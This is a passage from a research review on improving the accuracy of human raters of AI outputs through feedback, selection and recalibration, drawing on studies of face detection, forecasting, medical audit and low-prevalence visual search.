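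More confident people did worse when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, and less confident people did worse when it was wrong. About four-fifths of people were overconfident, and those with the lowest ability were among the worst calibrated. So the people who could gain the most from the AI were often ill-equipped to use it.

Caplin and colleagues estimated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. Without the AI, a person at the 75th percentile was predicted to be 5.8 points more accurate than one at the 25th. The AI narrowed this gap to 3.9 points, and perfect calibration would narrow it to 2.3. But nobody in the experiment received feedback. The estimate assumes that people who learned to be well calibrated would use the AI as well as those who already were. The researchers leave open whether training can achieve this, and for whom.

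If calibration feedback works, it should help most with weak, overconfident raters who have an accurate assistant. The tutorial experiment offers some support for this, since people who had overrated themselves seemed to use advice better afterwards, but that result is hard to trust because it may reflect luck.

### Is self-knowledge a fixed trait?

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, argue that calibration, or how well people know their own limits, is a stable trait and that companies should select reviewers for it. If they are right, feedback would help less. Their evidence is observational and comes from six months of logs from an accounting system, in which 483 bookkeepers made 541,621 decisions to confirm or correct an AI's categorisation of financial transactions.

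The logs contain no independently correct answers, so Sinha and Pandey counted a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it. Reviewers also didn't state their confidence, so Sinha and Pandey inferred it from behaviour such as rarely revising one's own decisions. Among reviewers who rarely revised their own decisions, they found one group with 99.2% of corrections never overturned and another, which they call overconfident, with only 5.2%.

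Sinha and Pandey formed the groups by splitting reviewers at a survival rate of 85%, so some gap was inevitable. The gap is still strikingly large, but overconfidence isn't the only possible cause. Two bookkeepers who disagreed about how to categorise a client's payments could produce the same record.

Sinha and Pandey's main evidence for a fixed trait is that corrections by new reviewers survived about as often as those by reviewers with more than 16 weeks' experience. But the rate stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% throughout, which left almost no room for improvement, and an average across all reviewers could hide individuals who improved or got worse. More experience also didn't mean more feedback. Sinha and Pandey accept that deliberate, repeated outcome feedback might improve calibration, but say that ordinary work in this system didn't provide it.

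How well people know their own accuracy may also depend on the task. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 young adults to tell real faces and voices from artificial ones. People's confidence tracked their accuracy for faces but not for voices.

### Gifted and ordinary observers

Experiments on AI-made faces are a cleaner test of whether talented people gain more. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary people with super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The researchers had identified the super-recognisers through earlier face-recognition tests and used different people in the trained and untrained groups, so regression to the mean can't explain the gains.

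The training took about five minutes. It pointed out typical flaws in AI-made faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and then gave feedback on ten practice faces. In one version of the main test, people saw a real face beside an AI-made one and had to pick the AI-made one.

| Group | Accuracy without training | Accuracy with training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 42% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers | 54% | 64% |

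Untrained ordinary people did worse than chance because they tended to find the artificial faces more real than the real ones. Training brought them roughly to chance, while trained super-recognisers clearly beat it. Gray and colleagues call the training effect similar in both groups because the difference was not statistically significant. But the super-recognisers' estimated gain was about 1.7 times as large, both in this test and in another that showed one face at a time. The experiment can't rule out that gifted people gain more, but it provides no evidence that they gain less. It also can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the advice about flaws.

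Longer training can help people of all abilities. In Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, all 45 participants improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best became almost perfect. Their confidence also began to match their accuracy. A separate group took the test twice without training, and the researchers concluded that practice did not explain the gains. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, the researchers drew people's attention to six general qualities, such as symmetry and attractiveness, rather than to flaws. People tend to take these qualities as signs of a real face, even though AI-made faces have more of them.

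Results were less consistent in an experiment with professionals. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on telling AI-made images from photographs, and accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics started lowest, at 63%, and gained 9.2 points. Those with up to a year's experience gained 5.4 points, and those with more than a year's gained 2.0.

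The pattern reverses when the same analysts are grouped by how often they used generative AI. Those who rarely used it started lowest and gained only 2.9 points, compared with 7.2 for frequent users, so the results don't consistently show that beginners gain most. Each group contained only about ten people, and Kamali and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

### Train everyone or select the best?

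A developer can also raise accuracy by keeping only the best raters. How well this works depends on how much raters truly differ. In the pool described earlier, with an average of 70% and a true spread of 5 points, the quarter of raters who score highest on 20 items would have a true accuracy of only about 73% on average, because many of them were lucky. Testing everyone on 200 items would raise that to about 75%, and even if the developer knew each rater's ability perfectly, it would reach only 76%. Feedback that added five points to everyone's accuracy would do about as well as selection on 200 items, and the developer would keep all the raters.

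If the true spread were 15 points, the quarter of raters who scored highest on 20 items would average roughly 85%, which few training programmes could match. Russell and colleagues found regular chatbot users who spotted nearly every AI-written article, which suggests that some tasks do have such a spread. Debate judges may differ widely too, but those in the study by Michael and colleagues had only about 22 sessions each, so a ranking by accuracy would depend heavily on luck.

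In the experiment with super-recognisers, selecting people for ability raised accuracy more than training did. Untrained super-recognisers were right 54% of the time, compared with 48% for trained ordinary people, and trained super-recognisers did best. But super-recognisers had to score at least two standard deviations above average on three tests, so they are too rare for a developer who needs thousands of raters to rely on. The tests also predict performance on this task imperfectly. Going by the averages and spreads that Gray and colleagues report, a trained ordinary person would beat a trained super-recogniser about a quarter of the time.

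Other shortcuts for selecting raters are worse. Sinha and Pandey built a score from reviewers' speed, consistency and reluctance to revise their own decisions. Among reviewers who seldom revised, those whose corrections rarely survived scored higher than those whose corrections almost always did. Skill at one task may also reveal little about skill at another, since Ivory and colleagues found no evidence that people good at spotting artificial faces were also good at spotting artificial voices. Developers therefore need scored items from the actual task to select raters, just as they do to give feedback.

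Scored items can be used for both feedback and selection, but it makes more sense to give everyone feedback first, then select raters by their scores on new items. Selecting first would discard people like the consistently wrong readers in the Czech trial, who might have become good raters once corrected.

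## How long do the gains last?

Nobody has followed people who judge AI outputs for long enough to know how long the gains last. Nearly every trial described so far tested people while they were still getting feedback or soon after it ended. One follow-up of people who had learned to spot AI-made faces found no clear loss after five months. In other fields, training and feedback have often kept most of their effect for two months to a year, though some gains roughly halved once feedback stopped. What raters learn about a particular AI model can also go out of date, even if they remember it perfectly.

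### Three ways to lose a gain

Raters may be more accurate only while they are getting feedback. People who expect feedback on every item may read more slowly and check more, then relax when it stops. In that case, their accuracy would fall because the feedback had only made them try harder and hadn't taught them to judge better.

Raters may also forget. Someone who discovered that fluent replies are often wrong could drift back to trusting them after weeks of unmarked work.

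What raters learned may also stop working when the AI's outputs change. In the Czech trial, a rater who always picked the less readable text as the human one would have been right about 70% of the time. If a newer model's text were more readable than the human text in only 40% of pairs, the same rule would be right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

All of these look like falling accuracy, but they need different remedies. To tell them apart, a researcher could give feedback to a random half of a group of raters, stop it, and test everyone without feedback the next day and again three months later. The later test would include outputs from the model the raters had practised on and from a newer one. Raters should not have seen any of the test items before, or they could remember the answers.

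The table uses invented figures to show how each kind of fading would look. Each figure is the gain, in percentage points, over raters who never had feedback.

| What is happening | Last day of feedback | Next day, no feedback | Three months later, old model | Three months later, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters try harder only while someone marks them | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raters forget | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
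| The lesson expires | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Researchers need a comparison group without feedback because accuracy can drift for other reasons, and a newer model's outputs may be harder for everyone to judge. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets in several batches. Their agreement fell sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, and over time they gave the same label in longer and longer runs. If someone had withdrawn feedback just before the fifth batch, the annotators would have seemed to be forgetting what they had learned from it.

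Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose feedback raises accuracy from 55% to 65%, and half of that gain later disappears. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the researcher would need about 3,000 judgements from each group at each test, for example from 100 raters judging 30 items each. That is about twice as many as it takes to detect a five-point difference between the groups in a single test.

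### How soon studies tested people

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of AI-related judgement. The researchers tested 524 people on real faces and faces from five image generators, then retested 342 of them five months later. Other studies measured the effect of feedback or training much sooner.

| When researchers measured the effect | Studies |
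|---|---|
| While feedback was still on | Milička and colleagues; Jakesch and colleagues; Dugan and colleagues; Michael and colleagues |
| Soon after, usually in the same session | Clark and colleagues; He and colleagues; Ma and colleagues; Jones and colleagues; Gray and colleagues; Kamali and colleagues; *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* |
| Five months later | Guo and colleagues |

Studies that measured people only while they were receiving feedback can't fully separate learning from extra effort. A test later in the same session separates them better, but it provides almost no evidence about forgetting. Kamali and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study of their own training for intelligence analysts and suggest retesting people after days or weeks.

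The results from Guo and colleagues are encouraging. Across 20 comparisons between the original test and the follow-up, changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 7.3% to a rise of 6.4%, and none of the falls was statistically significant. The rises and falls roughly balance, as they would if people had lost little and chance accounted for the rest. But a third of the participants did not return, and those who did may have been the most interested. The training also consisted of guides to visual flaws, so the study can't show whether people remember what they work out from outcome feedback equally well.

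No published study appears to have withdrawn feedback from working annotators or content moderators and tested them weeks later. Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, followed 47 annotators for about a year as they wrote conversations for testing chatbots. Seven worked at IBM and got feedback directly from the researchers. The other 40 worked for an outside service, hired by IBM, that passed messages along. The IBM annotators wrote better conversations, but they were also paid by the hour while the others were paid per task, and the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. Feedback continued throughout, so the study could not measure what happens after it stops.

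Practice alone may do little to improve agreement between raters. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then labelled some of the same texts again after a long annotation job. Their average time per text fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, but their agreement with one another barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

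### Cues that disappear from newer models

To prepare their training, Guo and colleagues examined 100 faces from each of the five generators and counted how often each kind of flaw appeared. Teeth of the wrong number or shape appeared in 20 to 50% of images from two of the older generators, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD, but in none from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. Abnormal skin patterns were visible in more than half the images from three generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, but in none from GPT-5.

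A rater could remember Gray and colleagues' advice about misplaced teeth for years, yet find it useless for judging faces generated by GPT-5. The expert reader who relied on informality had the same problem with o1-pro's articles.

But newer models have their own flaws. Overly smooth hair was absent from the StyleGAN images but appeared in 20 to 50% of the GPT-5 images. Guo and colleagues also found that faces from newer generators were not always harder to detect. People can therefore still detect generated faces after the old cues stop working, as long as someone teaches them the new ones. Training on a specific generator's flaws usually produced larger gains than general training, which is a reason to update the examples whenever the model changes.

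What raters learn about judging whether answers are correct can also become outdated when the model changes. They might learn that a chatbot often invents citations, then waste time checking citations after its developer has fixed the fault. Even their calibration can become outdated. A rater who learned to say 70% because they were right 70% of the time will be overconfident if a new model makes subtler errors and the rater is now right only 60% of the time.

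### Forecasters who kept getting scores

The Good Judgment Project, whose forecasters inspired Irving and Askell's hopes for debate judges, provides evidence over a much longer period. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three tournament years of about nine months each. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams of about 15, and to receive training or not.

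People completed the hour-long training online before making any forecasts. It taught them to consider how often similar events had happened and to average different opinions, and it warned them about overconfidence. They also took a quiz in which they stated their confidence and then saw how accurate they had been.

Moore and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of training forecasters faded during the year. The gains were small, partly because even untrained forecasters were well calibrated. Among forecasters working alone, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.3 percentage points without training and by 2.0 points with it. In teams, the gap was 2.8 points without training and 0.7 with it, though the reduction in teams was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

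However, all forecasters continued to get feedback. They saw a leaderboard and their own Brier scores, which the project updated whenever a question closed. Moore and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have helped preserve the effect of the training. If so, the effect of an hour of training might fade faster among raters who get no scores afterward.

Feedback alone did not seem to make people steadily better calibrated. Forecasters with two or three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Moore and colleagues point out that learning and forgetting could have cancelled each other out, but they had no direct evidence of either. To separate the two, they would have needed a group that took the training and then forecast without seeing any scores.

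Training also improved accuracy in each of the project's four years. Trained people working alone had Brier scores 6 to 12% better than untrained ones, and they were ahead both early and late in the season. The project revised its course every year, so these results don't show that the benefit of an hour of training lasts four years.

The long success of the project's superforecasters is even harder to credit to feedback. Each year, the project picked the most accurate 2% of forecasters and put them together in elite teams. In an earlier analysis, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together all improved calibration and resolution. Superforecasters were selected for accuracy and had skilled teammates, practice and feedback, so a developer who copied only the feedback should not expect the same results.

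### Bias training after two or three months

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether one training session could reduce common errors of judgement for months. One error was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Participants either watched a 30-minute video explaining three biases or played a computer game about the same biases for about an hour. At the end of each level, the game showed players how biased their decisions had been and gave them more practice.

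The researchers tested everyone before training, immediately after, and 8 weeks later. A second experiment covered three other biases, with the final test after 12 weeks.

| Training | Fall in bias straight after | Fall in bias at follow-up | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, 8 weeks | 46% | 35% | 75% |
| Video, 8 weeks | 19% | 20% | All |
| Game, 12 weeks | 32% | 24% | 74% |
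| Video, 12 weeks | 26% | 19% | 75% |

People who played the game kept about three-quarters of their improvement. In the first experiment, they were also less prone to forms of confirmation bias that the game had not covered, and they still were after eight weeks. This matters for raters because they rarely see the same problem twice.

In the first experiment, the game's lead over the video shrank from 28 percentage points to 15. The game gave personal feedback, but it also took twice as long and included practice, so the lead may not be due to the feedback. Morewedge and colleagues say more research is needed to learn why the game worked better.

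People forgot the names and definitions of the biases faster than they lost the habits they had learned. Training improved their ability to recognise and distinguish the biases, but only 37 to 54% of that improvement remained at follow-up. A developer who quizzed raters on the guidelines after three months might therefore overestimate how much they had lost. Testing their judgement on scored items would be a better check.

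The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the lasting improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. About a fifth of the participants missed the follow-up. If those who had learned least were the most likely to miss it, the shares in the table are too high.

### Doctors after feedback stops

Doctors regularly receive reports that compare their work with a standard or with their colleagues' work, a practice called audit and feedback. The 2026 edition of *Audit and feedback*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials. In the trials that compared feedback with no feedback, feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals did what they should by a median of 2.7 percentage points. The average gain was 6.2 points (interval 4.1 to 8.2) in a meta-analysis that gave more weight to larger samples.

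Even those modest gains may not come from feedback alone, since more than half of the groups in the trials also received education and some received reminders. The averages also don't show what happens when feedback stops. A few other studies do, and their results differ.

*Persistence of Social Norms Feedback on Postsurgery Opioid Prescribing Behavior* (Zanocco, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which surgeons kept nearly all of their improvement after feedback stopped. For a year, some surgeons got monthly emails if they had prescribed more opioids than guidelines recommend. The emails compared their prescribing with either the guidelines or their peers' prescribing. In the year after the emails stopped, these surgeons exceeded the guidelines in about 25% of cases, compared with 36% for surgeons who had never had feedback. The difference was still there in the twelfth month.

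In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, by contrast, about half the gain disappeared. Doctors in 29 practices prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before an education and feedback programme, 23.0% during it, and 28.9% in the 14 months after feedback ended. The study compared the same practices over time, so other changes might explain part of the rise.

*The impact of removing financial incentives and/or audit and feedback* (Hocking, Wood and colleagues, 2022) shows how before-and-after comparisons can exaggerate the effect of removing feedback. An earlier trial had given Australian clinics quarterly feedback and small payments to encourage chlamydia testing among young patients. The researchers then randomly chose some clinics to lose the feedback. Testing in those clinics fell from 21.0% to 11.6% of patients, but it also fell in the clinics that kept the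 feedback, from 19.9% to 14.5%. After adjustment, removing the feedback accounted for a drop of only 2.6 percentage points (interval 0.1 to 5.4).

The kind of task may explain some of these differences. A surgeon can get used to prescribing a smaller amount and then do so without thinking, but offering a test to someone who came in about something else takes effort each time. If the same is true of raters, a fixed routine such as running every piece of code should outlast a general intention to be careful. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in country, feedback and design. Doctors usually know what the guidelines recommend, so these studies are better evidence of how long people keep up a practice than of how long they remember how to tell a good answer from a bad one.

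### When to refresh

The right feedback schedule depends on why the gain is fading. If raters try harder only while someone is scoring them, an occasional refresher will help for just a day or two, so they need to keep getting a few scored items and seeing their results.

If raters forget, a developer can space refreshers according to how fast they do so. In the bias experiment with an eight-week gap, the game's players kept 75% of their gain. If they lost a constant share of what remained each week, the time until only 80% remained was

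$$t=8\times\frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln(1/0.75)}\approx 6.2\text{ weeks}$$

The same calculation for the 12-week experiment gives about nine weeks. A developer who wanted raters to keep at least four-fifths of a similar gain would therefore refresh their training every six to nine weeks. This interval is only a starting point for a trial, because it assumes that raters forget at the same rate as people trained against bias. People also often forget fastest at first, which would mean refreshing sooner.

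There is little direct evidence about repeating feedback. Cochrane reviewers were surprised to find that trials with repeated feedback tended to report smaller effects. Researchers may have repeated feedback where habits were hardest to change, so this doesn't mean that repetition does harm. In a conference abstract on three urgent-care centres, Perez, Loza-Zamora and colleagues (2026) report that monthly feedback was followed by a fall in inappropriate antibiotic prescribing from 41.7% to 32.3%. The rate was 32.6% in the 17 months after feedback stopped, then 24.4% after it resumed. The resumed feedback may have produced a further gain, but there were no comparison centres, and the researchers describe the reduction as non-significant.

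A refresher may also need to include more than new scores. *Evaluation of a pharmacist-led actionable audit and feedback intervention* describes a trial in 72 English general practices, some of which had a pharmacist's help for 12 weeks as well as written feedback. The practices received the written feedback again after 6 and 12 months, but the effect on risky prescribing had waned by 12 months. The paper concludes that when feedback is part of a package, organisers must repeat the whole package. Raters who first learned from explained examples would therefore need new explained examples as well as new scores.

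Developers can check whether the gains have faded by including scored items without showing raters the results. Twenty items are too few to measure one rater's accuracy well, but 100 raters judging 20 items each would give the group's average accuracy to within about two percentage points. Refreshers take time away from rating, so it makes sense to hold them only when a check shows a decline or the model has changed.

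When the model changes, how long ago raters got feedback matters less. Repeating old examples could strengthen their reliance on a rule that no longer works, so the scored items have to come from the new model. A developer that replaces its model every two months would need new items at least that often, even if its raters never forgot anything.

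## When does feedback teach raters the wrong thing?

Even up-to-date scored items with correct answers can teach raters a bad habit. If nearly all the items are harmless replies, raters learn that "harmless" is nearly always the right answer, and they start to miss the few harmful ones. This is the best-documented way for feedback to mislead raters. Feedback can also mislead them if the answers are wrong or debatable, if they recognise the scored items, or if their attention shifts from the replies to their own performance.

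### Learning to say no

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect comes mostly from people's threshold for saying yes. Suppose a blood cell's appearance is equally common among blasts and normal cells. The chance that the cell is a blast is then 50% if half of all cells are blasts, but 20% if only a fifth are. In the second case, anyone who wants to be right as often as possible should say it isn't a blast.

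Signal detection theory makes this more precise. It assumes that each cell gives the rater an impression of varying strength, and that blasts give stronger impressions on average, by $d'$ standard deviations. The rater says "blast" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. To be right as often as possible when a share $\pi$ of the cells are blasts, the rater should set the threshold above the midpoint of the two averages by

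$$c=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At 50% prevalence, $c$ is zero, and a rater with a $d'$ of 1.5 would miss 23% of blasts and wrongly flag 23% of other cells. At 20% prevalence, $c$ is about 0.9, and the same rater would miss 57% of blasts and wrongly flag 5% of other cells. So learning from feedback to say "blast" less often helps a rater maximise accuracy, but it is the wrong lesson if a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

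*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their discrimination did not reliably change. The rise was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every item than in studies that gave none (interval 0.1 to 1.9). Summaries after a block of items had no such effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication. Smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias.

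In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 people with professional experience of blood samples to each judge 360 cells with feedback and 360 without. In each set, half of the first 120 cells were blasts, but only a fifth of the rest were, and nobody told participants about the change. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast" once blasts were rarer, though the professionals' thresholds moved less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. Feedback did not improve discrimination in either group.

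The reluctance also continued after the feedback stopped. Novices who had feedback first ended that part with a long run of mostly normal cells. They then judged a set without feedback in which half the cells were blasts. Their average threshold implies that they missed about 70% of these blasts. Novices who began without feedback missed roughly 36% when judging the same mix.

Withholding feedback doesn't solve the problem, because people who judge vague categories without it can drift in the opposite direction. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged research proposals without feedback. As unethical proposals became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous ones unethical. Raters looking for harmful replies might also grow stricter as a model improves, which would hide some of the improvement.

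### Changing the mix of scored items

If feedback teaches raters what to expect, a developer can change that expectation by choosing which items to score. Epping and colleagues tested this in DiagnosUs contests with 290 people. Blasts made up 20% of the unscored images in every contest, but they made up 20% of the scored images in some contests and 50% in others.

Balancing the scored items between blasts and other cells reduced misses and increased false alarms. When only 20% of the scored items were blasts, contestants missed 35 to 40% of the blasts among the unmarked images and wrongly flagged 10 to 15% of the other cells. With balanced scored items, the two error rates were much closer together.

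The contestants' error rates when 20% of images showed blasts imply a discrimination score ($d'$) of about 1.5. If balanced feedback made their two error rates equal without changing their discrimination, each would be about 23%. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, misses would fall from about 75 to 45, while false alarms would rise from about 100 to 180. That is nearly three more false alarms for each extra blast caught, which is worthwhile if someone can quickly recheck whatever raters flag. But overall accuracy would fall from about 83% to 77%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that balanced feedback had done harm.

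Some of the change might have come just from seeing more blasts. Scored items made up a third of the images, so contestants whose scored items were half blasts saw 30% blasts overall instead of 20%. But in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people didn't adjust their thresholds without feedback, which suggests that the feedback matters more.

Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of items with known answers. One has the same prevalence as the real work and is used to measure how well raters are doing. The other is used for feedback and can include more of what raters tend to miss. Developers can tell whether they need that adjustment by counting misses and false alarms separately. A miss rate far above the false-alarm rate suggests that raters have become too reluctant to say yes.

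### When more raters make it worse

Majority voting can make the effect of this reluctance worse. If each rater misses more than half the blasts, as the students did when blasts were rare, adding votes raises the miss rate.

Real raters also tend to miss the same cells. In the contests where 20% of the scored items were blasts, majority votes of nine raters missed 28% of the blasts. If the raters had made independent errors at the average rate, the votes would have missed between 17 and 27%.

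Contestants who gave probabilities provided more information. Averaging preserves the difference between answers of 40% and 2%, whereas a vote counts both as "no". Averaging nine people's raw probabilities missed far fewer blasts than counting nine votes did.

Epping and colleagues then tried to correct the remaining bias by recalibrating the contestants' stated probabilities. They used the formula from the AI-display experiment on blood cells, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a slope and adds an intercept. They estimated the slope and intercept for each contestant from the scored items, then used them to correct that person's answers on the unmarked images. They also averaged nine people's corrected probabilities and applied the formula again, this time fitted to the averages.

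The table shows the results when 20% of the scored items were blasts. An answer above 50% counts as "blast".

| Labels | Blasts missed | Other cells wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no votes | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually, then averaged | About 55% | Under 3% |
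| Nine people, corrected individually and again after averaging | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting individuals made their misses much worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that individual correction can be unstable because each person sees few scored images. Someone who judged the minimum of 200 images saw about 67 scored ones, of which only about 13 were blasts.

But even a perfect correction would probably have increased misses. When only a fifth of cells are blasts, a person who often confuses blasts with other cells should rarely be more than 50% sure of seeing a blast. The corrected error rates are close to the 57% misses and 5% false alarms that signal detection theory predicts for someone who can tell the cells apart as well as these contestants and tries to be right as often as possible. Correcting individuals' judgments also raised overall accuracy from about 83% to 86%. The correction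 worked as intended, but the 50% cutoff gave misses and false alarms equal weight.

Averaging the raters' estimates then understated their combined evidence. Suppose a fifth of cells are blasts and a well-calibrated rater gives one cell a 40% chance of being a blast. The rater's evidence has raised the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of about 2.7. If three raters each say 40% based on independent evidence, the odds should be multiplied by that factor three times, which makes the probability 83%, but the average of their estimates is still 40%.

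Raters who look at the same image don't have fully independent evidence, but their averages were too low in a consistent way. In one set of labels, about three-quarters of the cells with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts, while almost none of those with averages below 14% were. Applying a slope of 3 and an intercept of 2.8 to the log-odds, for example, would turn an average of 36% into 75% and an average of 10% into 2%. The second correction moved many missed blasts above 50%, with few extra false alarms. It also allowed additional raters to reduce misses, whereas without it the miss rate stayed around 55% however many people judged each image.

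The benefits carried over to image-recognition networks trained on labels from these contests. Networks trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts and were much better calibrated than the others. But every network was worse calibrated than its training labels, so developers may need to recalibrate the network as well.

Recalibration also depends on the mix of scored items. If half the scored items are blasts but only a fifth of the real images are, a formula fitted to the scored items will tend to give blast probabilities that are too high. Subtracting $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, from the intercept corrects this, as long as raters respond to each kind of cell the same way in both sets.

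### What airport screening adds

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which airport screeners searched five sets of bag X-rays for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were common only in the fourth set. Screeners detected them better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

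*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets. Slowing people down and having them search in pairs did not work. Only inserting short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls on 250 screens, a tenth of which contained a T. They added 50 screens that supplied extra targets and feedback. Detection on the original screens improved by about as much when the added screens were scattered throughout as when they came together. False alarms stayed rare, perhaps because a T is easier to recognise than a blast once someone has looked at it.

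In the next experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. Their detection of a letter improved more the more often it appeared in the additional screens. If nearly all of a developer's harmful scored items concern weapons, raters may get better at noticing dangerous advice about weapons but not about medicine. The harmful scored items need to cover each kind of harm that matters, and a developer should check the miss rate for each kind separately.

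Many countries require airports to use something similar to scored items: software that adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted it. Becker and colleagues suggest that these images may directly improve detection, as well as help train and monitor screeners. Their final experiment suggests that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

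False feedback can have the same effect. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told people they had missed targets on some screens that contained none, and the people then detected more real targets. This would be a bad way to train raters, because telling them that a harmless reply is harmful also gives them a false example of harm. Showing them more replies that really are harmful avoids that problem.

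### Wrong or debatable answers

Errors in an answer key, like mistakes by the reviewers who might grade red-teamers, give the best raters the most reason to distrust their feedback. Even if the key is 95% correct, a rater who is 90% accurate will find that about a third of its corrections are wrong, assuming the key's errors and the rater's are independent.

Even specialists often disagree about the correct answers. The three specialists who classified the images used by Lyu and colleagues agreed on only 547 of 748 cells, or 73%. The researchers used all 748 because they had no others, and acknowledge that the imperfect labels could have added noise to their results.

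Random errors in an answer key mainly make learning harder. For example, people who saw explanations that were 85% correct never clearly beat chance. Consistent errors can do more damage because raters can learn them. If the person who wrote the key tended to accept confident medical advice without checking it, raters would learn to do the same, and their scores against the key would rise as their judgement got worse.

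A developer can detect whether raters are learning an answer key's mistakes by having specialists check a fresh sample of the raters' work. If raters' scores on the key rise but their accuracy on the fresh sample doesn't, the key may be at fault. The developer can also look for items where good raters all reject the key's answer. Suppose 5% of a key's answers are wrong, and three raters who are each right 80% of the time all reject the same answer. If the question has two possible answers, and the raters' errors are independent of each other and of the key's, there is about a 77% chance that the key is wrong. The developer should stop using such items until someone has rechecked them, and raters should have a way to dispute a correction.

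### Scored items that raters recognise

Raters may also learn to recognise the scored items instead of learning the task. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, warn that raters can work out which items are likely to be scored because the set of scored items is usually small. Raters might then judge only those items carefully.

Honest raters can have the same problem because they remember answers. Suppose a developer has 100 scored items and shows each rater a random 20 of them every day. By the sixth day, a rater has already seen about two-thirds of that day's items. The rater's scores could rise steadily without any improvement in judging new items.

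Small details of a design can also reveal answers. To make blasts rare, Epping and colleagues reused images of normal cells at different angles but did not rotate the blasts among the unmarked images. A contestant who recognised a cell from an earlier image could have concluded that it wasn't a blast. There is no sign that anyone did, but a developer who uses variants to enlarge a set of scored items should include variants from both categories.

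The clearest sign that a rater recognizes scored items is much better performance on old ones than on new ones. The developer can replace the items regularly or mark them openly. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested several standard methods of quality control on people who drew boxes around objects in images. Only openly marked scored items, with periodic feedback on accuracy, improved quality. But people may try harder on items they know are scored, so the developer would still need some hidden items to measure ordinary work.

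### Disagreement that developers should keep

On matters of taste, such as whether a joke is offensive, an answer key that records the majority's view may lead raters who disagree to give the answer they expect to find in the key instead of their own.

Feedback that pushes raters to agree with the majority can distort a reward model. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one reply to another purely on taste. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model of preferences, the reward model learns a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If feedback leads most of the minority to switch their answers without changing their tastes, so that 95% choose the same reply, the gap grows to $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. The language model then gets a much stronger push towards the majority's taste.

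No published trial appears to have measured how much real disagreement feedback removes from ratings of AI outputs. To find out, a developer could give feedback to a random half of its raters and compare how much the raters in each half disagree with one another on new items. It would be a good sign if the raters who got feedback disagreed less about facts and were also more accurate, but less disagreement about matters of taste would suggest that they were learning to conform.

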